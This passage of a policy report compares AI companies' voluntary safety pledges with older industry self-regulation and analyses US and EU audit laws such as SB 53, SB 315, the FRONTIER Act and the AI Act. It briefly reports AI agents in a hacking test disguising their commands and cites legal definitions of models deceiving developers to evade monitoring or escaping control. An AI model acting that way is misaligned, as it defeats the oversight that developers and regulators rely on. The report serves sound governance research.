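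The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have encouraged them to do what they promised, or they may already have had the staff and the inclination to do it.

The next major set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks, their written plans for assessing and reducing severe risks. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a strong commitment to put prevention ahead of commercial pressure.

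The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Late that year, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

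A company that publishes a framework has technically kept its promise, but outsiders also need to know what the framework commits it to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious finding was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterward whether it had done what it promised.

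### What the company rankings measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, for being open about how it builds and distributes its models, yet it is one of the Seoul signatories that have not published a framework for severe risks.

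The AI Safety Index has an even wider scope. For it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

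These grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. The graders also chose their own weights for the 37 indicators. More fundamentally, the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. For example, the index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented on the basis of Anthropic's own survey answer.

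Rankings seem to get companies' attention. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. He has reason to want this to be true, but five of the nine companies answered the survey, and he recalls almost no interest at the start.

### Promises that companies withdrew

The index's most troubling finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The four companies had also gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models.

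Anthropic explained its reasons in the most detail. Its original policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a given level of capability, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list a commitment to pause among its features. In February 2026 the company replaced this arrangement with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding but will grade itself on in public. Every three to six months it publishes risk reports, some of which outsiders must review.

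Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second was that the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so the government action Anthropic had hoped for had not happened. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the most demanding safeguards. A RAND report had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

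Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." This reasoning has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, companies that take less care will lead AI development.

But outsiders had relied on the old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A reader replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times.

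Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. However, a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it would hold when the company had strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic removed this one before that happened. Because companies can change their own rules in a few weeks, they can improve them quickly but also drop the inconvenient ones. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they supported a possible pause, but only if the other leading developers, including those in China, stopped too.

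### Responsible Care: a program without penalties

Older industries provide better evidence, because researchers can sometimes compare what companies promised with what they did. Five years after the Bhopal disaster, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

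King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. Federal law required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and calculated

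*relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.*

A plant with a positive figure was dirtier than its peers. The researchers combined the figures for each company's plants into one company figure and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Companies were more likely to belong to the program if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After it began, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which followed each company over time to control for characteristics that didn't change. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so that analysis had few membership changes to draw on. King and Lenox therefore warned against asserting strongly that the program did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

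Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The program may also have helped with things the study didn't measure, such as worker accidents. But the result shows how misleading an industry's own figures can be. The association could truthfully have advertised that total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, even though its members were doing no better than non-members. Outsiders could find that out only because a law required both groups to report their emissions. No comparable data exist for AI companies.

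By 2002 the industry association had responded by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that credited the research with directly helping the program achieve its promise. He adds that the more effective programs tend to face outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

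### INPO and Underwriters Laboratories: pressure from insurers and regulators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Teams of INPO staff and experts from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and give their criticisms to its chief executive in person. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the head of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission said these inspections were far more intrusive than his own agency's.

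In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91% and had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. These figures come from INPO's own president, and they compare plants over time rather than members with non-members. Federal oversight, new equipment and experience presumably account for some of the improvement.

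INPO has no legal authority, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office. But it can hurt a member that ignores it. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them. INPO can take a complaint to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO's rating of a plant also affects what the industry's mutual insurer charges. If all this fails, INPO can tell the regulator. King and Lenox found that it had done so twice, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

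Nuclear utilities were also unusually well placed to police one another. There were few of them, regulation limited competition, and each knew that another company's accident could ruin its own business. AI developers, by contrast, compete intensely, and one that delays a model may lose customers the same month.

INPO does much more to improve plants than to inform the public about them. It has sent its evaluations to members and the mutual insurer and let the regulator read them, but it keeps them from the public because it thinks people would be less candid if their criticisms might appear in the press. That may well be true, but the audit office found that about 12 times in two years, the regulator had not issued its own public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

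Underwriters Laboratories (UL) provides much more visible assurance, because products that manufacturers submit can carry the UL mark if they pass its tests. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who were worried about the new electrical wiring. Inspectors make unannounced visits to factories to check that the goods still match the tested sample, which deals with manufacturers who submit a good prototype and then make poor products.

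No federal law requires the UL mark on most household goods, but a manufacturer without it may struggle to sell. Large retailers ask for certification, and local inspectors look for it when they enforce electrical codes. Federal workplace rules also require much electrical equipment to be approved by a recognized laboratory, such as UL. Nobody knows how many fires this system has prevented, but the testing made commercial sense because the insurers who first paid for it also paid for fire damage. The mark is useful to shoppers because people with money at stake, or with the power to reject an installation, take it seriously.

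AI developers so far face few penalties for breaking voluntary commitments. A company that doesn't fulfill the Seoul commitments doesn't lose its insurance, its ability to sell through retailers or its license to operate.

### Where the incentives run out

Customers may pay too little to protect bystanders, but defenders of voluntary checks reply that a disaster harming bystanders would destroy the company's reputation and perhaps its industry's, as nuclear executives understood. This incentive is strongest for accidents that are sudden, conspicuous and easy to trace, and weaker for a slow increase in fraud or an attack in which nobody can establish which model helped. King and Lenox also noticed that the chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, not the air and water, and that a trade association can improve a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing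 pollution.

Cost is a harder problem for voluntary measures. A developer that spends months on extra testing, or refuses to release a profitable model, bears the cost alone while its rivals carry on. Defenders of voluntary measures argue that companies imitate one another, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top." Other companies did copy Anthropic's safety policy, and some copied its screening for biological weapons. But Anthropic says it could put those safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and it withdrew the commitments that it thought no company could meet alone. Competitors could agree to adopt the expensive measures together, but King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far companies can penalize one another for breaking such an agreement.

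A developer can also decline whichever check is most likely to embarrass it. None of the three companies that failed the 2026 AI Safety Index had answered its survey, though one of them, xAI, had responded in previous years. Of the 23 companies approached for the transparency index, only seven prepared their own reports. Defenders of voluntary checks answer that customers can draw their own conclusions from a public refusal, but even the Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble distinguishing companies with poor practices from those that merely disclose little.

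Even INPO now has this problem. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors has joined its scheme for suppliers, and another told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully. INPO says it is talking to a dozen other reactor companies, and insurers may eventually insist on its standards. Until they do, the newcomers can build without INPO. Meanwhile, the federal regulator is planning fewer inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's own safety culture.

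Mistral offered a different defense, telling Axios that the safety index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need and whose models anyone can examine independently. Letting anyone examine a model is an advantage over admitting only the testers a developer likes. But the weights don't show outsiders what risks Mistral considered before releasing them, or what would persuade it to hold back the next model. The safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul should cover both.

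## American law: from published safety plans to required audits

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, as many of them had promised to do in Seoul. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. Two stronger proposals, the federal FRONTIER Act and California's Assure Act, are still bills.

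| Measure | Status | Who has the main duties | Required outside check | Time allowed to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law since September 2025 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | None | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law since December 2025 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | None | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law since July 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours |
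| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | Frontier developers that over three years spend at least $1 billion on AI and take in more than $50 million | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the very largest | 72 hours |
| Assure Act (California) | Bill | Frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Evaluators whom the state assigns | 24 hours |

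### The template that California and New York share

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required third-party audits, according to Lawfare. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June, and legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch." To meet opponents' objections, its backers had dropped a requirement for audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

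The law applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

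The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't prescribe what the company should do about any of them. As the committee put it, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. A smaller developer can cover only basics such as the model's intended uses, but a large one must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough, so the leading companies could mostly continue their existing reporting practices. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models,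 normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

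The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under this definition. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking, not deception, and a few had disguised their commands, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. *ASSURE Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether any incident in the law's first year met the threshold. It also notes that much of what the public knows about AI systems escaping control came from companies' voluntary reports.

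New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same main parts and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Two clauses of SB 53 give the framework legal force. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before employees use it. If the company had made this promise in Seoul and then skipped the tests, it would have risked little more than embarrassment. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general could seek one fine for breaking the framework, and another if the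 company had publicly claimed to have run the tests.

The ban on false statements also covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models, whether or not the statement concerns a framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This protects a company that honestly misjudged its model and makes heavy penalties less likely to discourage companies from investigating risks.

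However, both clauses are easiest to enforce when a company's promises are precise. A court could decide whether a company ran a particular test, but would struggle to decide whether it took "appropriate measures." Frameworks were already vague before the law, as Stelling and colleagues found, and a company's lawyers now have a reason to keep them that way. SB 53 also lets a developer drop a promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause, so a change like that would probably comply.

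Someone also has to notice when a company breaks its promise. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. Otherwise the state depends heavily on what companies publish or report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for claims about what happens inside a company. METR could check such claims at Anthropic only by reading unpublished material.

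### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of the Californian approach call it "trust but verify." Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence about how those practices work. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules.

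The California report that introduced the slogan emphasized the slogan's second half. In a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the experts wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. They considered independent verification necessary. SB 53 took up their recommendations on transparency, but after the audits were removed, it gave the state few means of verification.

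According to Singer and colleagues, much now depends on how California decides, as it implements the law, which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The level of detail matters most for enforcement, because an attorney general can't show that a company broke a commitment that is too vague. The Carnegie report also urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It calls SB 53 a critical first step that others should follow.

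Several contributors have since taken jobs at organizations with a direct interest in the subject. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and states that the contributors did their work on it before changing jobs.

### What Illinois requires

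The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, repeats much of SB 53 and adds the audits that California dropped. Like SB 53, it sets thresholds of more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency listing their major owners and contact details. They must have a framework from January 1, 2028. The audit requirement starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or later.

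The auditor has to check compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks. Besides the framework itself, that section requires release reports and bans false statements, so the auditor should also look for misleading public claims about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine it only indirectly, through the framework's commitments on responding to incidents.

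An auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but it can't make the payment or its size depend on the result.

The act doesn't define a financial interest. The rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but its effect on Accenture and METR is less clear. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion, and METR takes no fees but has accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

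The developer must give the auditor all materials that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. In return, the developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These rules make sense for files that would help a thief or a rival, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later. The act mentions only "materials" and gives no explicit right to interview employees or test models, although Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, considers access to people the most important kind.

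The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real authority. It must also name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and information they used, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

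Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited statement or fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Even if the state were certain to catch a first violation, the fine alone would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the company. The published report may be a stronger deterrent, because customers, insurers and journalists can read it. The act sets no penalty for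 an auditor that does careless work.

### Weaknesses in the Illinois audit

An audit can confirm that a company follows its framework without showing that the framework is adequate. Suppose a developer promises one quick test for dangerous biological knowledge and runs it. The auditor reports full compliance, even if the test could never have detected the danger. A competitor that promised ten demanding tests and completed nine would have to explain the deviation and might be fined. Readers who compared only the two verdicts would prefer the less careful company, and the competitor would have a reason to promise less next year.

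Supporters of "trust but verify" can answer that tests written into law might have been obsolete by 2028. Publishing the frameworks also lets experts compare them and criticize the weak ones, while an auditor confirms that the text matches practice. The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to keep specific tests out of a statute, but a public body could still set minimum requirements and update them, as the FRONTIER Act would provide.

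The act also requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are established rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the result. Accountants also have general standards for checking whether an organization has met non-financial requirements. An AI auditor could use these to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether the right executive approved the release.

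There are no generally accepted standards yet for how much evidence auditors need to show that a frontier model's safeguards work. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom had asked a group of experts whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit. In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives some of the reasons such standards are lacking: evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

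Other proposals have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its third-party audits and other requirements depend on prerequisites that it doesn't state.

Defenders of the Illinois law can reply that its wording lets auditors adopt better standards as they appear, and that a legal requirement gives people a reason to develop them before 2028. Each auditor must also describe its methods, so outsiders can compare audits. But if the standards aren't ready in time, two auditors could examine the same company, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the act. The attorney general would have little basis for arguing that an audit was too shallow.

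The developer also chooses the auditor. Fees that don't depend on the result remove the most direct incentive to please the client, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one, or require it to explain the change. Brundage and colleagues had specifically warned against letting developers shop for lenient auditors. Public companies also choose and pay their auditors, but a national board oversees those auditors, and SB 315 creates no equivalent for AI auditors. California passed laws in September 2026 to designate and register AI auditors, but didn't require developers to hire them. Supporters can fairly say that somebody has to pay the auditor, and that signing a public report puts the auditor's reputation at risk. Poor audits would be more likely to damage that reputation if someone regularly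 checked the auditor's work.

The most avoidable weakness is that the act gives the attorney general, on request, access only to a redacted copy of the report. A developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. An attorney general who sued the company could presumably demand the rest in court, but might need the redacted passages to know that there was a reason to sue.

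Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, since public agencies can leak, and the auditor, at least, will have seen the unredacted materials. But the Illinois act already addresses part of this problem by exempting any unredacted audit report that reaches the state from public-records requests. A version of California's vetoed SB 1047, as summarized by Legiplex, would have gone further by letting the attorney general see the full report on request.

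Annual audits will also have trouble keeping up with new models. A developer may release several models between audit reports, and SB 315 requires new disclosures for each one but doesn't require another audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would require a similar audit nationwide and add a more demanding check for the largest companies. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and records that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day.

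The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of duty, based on revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This category would include a well-funded laboratory whose revenue is below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

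Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The under secretary for AI security, an official in the Department of Commerce, would set minimum requirements for the framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act, with some changes. Auditors would have a right to see personnel and systems as well as documents. They would follow generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods," which does not imply that standards already exist. But they would check compliance only with the developer's framework, not with the rest of the disclosure rules.

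The bill is inconsistent about redactions. One clause gives the under secretary access to a redacted audit report. Another requires developers to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The second clause appears to apply to audit reports, in which case the federal regulator would see more than Illinois officials do.

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, so a company could no longer pass just by following a weak plan. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplement. If it found an imminent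 catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

The IVO assesses adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This test is hard to apply. If a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model could pass on a simple reading. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if they bore the risk while others received the benefits. The assessor would also have to forecast the model's benefits, and safety expertise is little help with that.

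The developer would still choose its IVO, but the license would give the government some control over quality. An IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It could lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. In return, it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would also remove a financial reason to be thorough.

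The fines are heavier than in Illinois because each day of a violation counts separately. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million. The ban on false statements is weaker, however, because it covers only those a developer knowingly makes in a release report. Illinois prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

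This difference matters because the bill would displace the state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations concerning transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the ban's targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate those who deploy AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Companies would follow one set of rules, but states could no longer correct a federal scheme that proved too weak.

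Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the bill, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying the duties to research and development spending would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September, including the audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. A company that already faces audits in Illinois might prefer a single national requirement, so the endorsement is weaker evidence that OpenAI wants audits than it would have been a year earlier.

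### The Assure Act

On December 7, 2026, California legislator Bauer-Kahan introduced the Assure Act (AB 1) to strengthen SB 53. The bill would require large developers to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done voluntarily. The state would assign the evaluators, whereas SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act leave that choice to developers. State assignment would partly address Gyges's objection to METR's position at Anthropic, but not the worry about cultural capture.

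Bauer-Kahan's office says developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The definition of a reportable incident would expand to include the previous summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain the incident or disclose information about it. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, regardless of how much they earn.

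In *RTFB*, a detailed commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. He notes that the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor and that the bill carries out recommendations from the expert report Newsom commissioned. He strongly supports the bill, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems first.

Even if the Assure Act passes, Congress could override it. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act supplies the text for one part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. The larger draft would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that it could conflict with some of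 California's proposals. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

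## European law: self-assessment, outside certification and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI much as older European laws regulate toys and medical devices. Before selling a product, a company has to show that it meets the legal requirements. The strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or identifies people by their faces. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. European law leaves most checks of high-risk systems to the companies that build them, whereas Illinois will make every large frontier developer hire an auditor.

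### Which systems need an outside check

A provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It shows that the system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 43*, describes two main procedures. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own work. In the second, the provider hires a notified body, which is an independent organization, often a private company, that an EU state has designated to assess products.

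| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Systems used in hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied official "harmonized" standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if those standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, or a public authority if the buyer is a police force, an immigration service or an EU institution |
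| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The act lists eight areas in which a stand-alone system can be high-risk, and biometrics is the only one where a provider may need an outside check. According to its preamble, the act limits outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and these systems pose a different kind of risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without the full legislative process, but it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments.

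Even AI inside a regulated product doesn't always get an outside check. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Its preamble states that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following harmonized standards, the manufacturer keeps that option but must also follow standards that cover the AI Act's requirements.

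### A hiring tool on its way to the CE mark

A company that sells software to read résumés and rank applicants would follow the internal-control procedure in the act's Annex VI, because hiring is one of the seven areas where providers assess their own systems.

The company starts by writing a technical file that describes what the tool is for, how it works, what data the company trained it on, how accurate it is and how a recruiter can overrule it. For this tool, the file should also explain how the company looked for bias against particular groups of applicants. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that assign responsibility for matters such as design, testing, data and handling incidents.

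Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the assessment in four brief points. The company checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements. It examines its own technical file to decide whether the tool complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file.

If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. Software can carry the mark digitally. The company registers the tool in an EU database and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

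The tool can now go on sale, although nobody outside the company has read the file. If the company's tests showed that the tool ranked women slightly lower for engineering jobs, and the company judged the gap acceptable, no outsider had to agree. The CE mark on this tool means that the company has declared its own product compliant. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number must appear with the mark, but many buyers won't know to look for it.

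The law still adds to a voluntary check, because the company can't skip the assessment or refuse to show an authority the file, and it risks a fine if the tool doesn't comply. Self-assessment is also much cheaper than sending every hiring tool in Europe to a certifier. But it deters careless companies only if authorities inspect enough files. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement will depend partly on whether member states designate national authorities and give them adequate resources.

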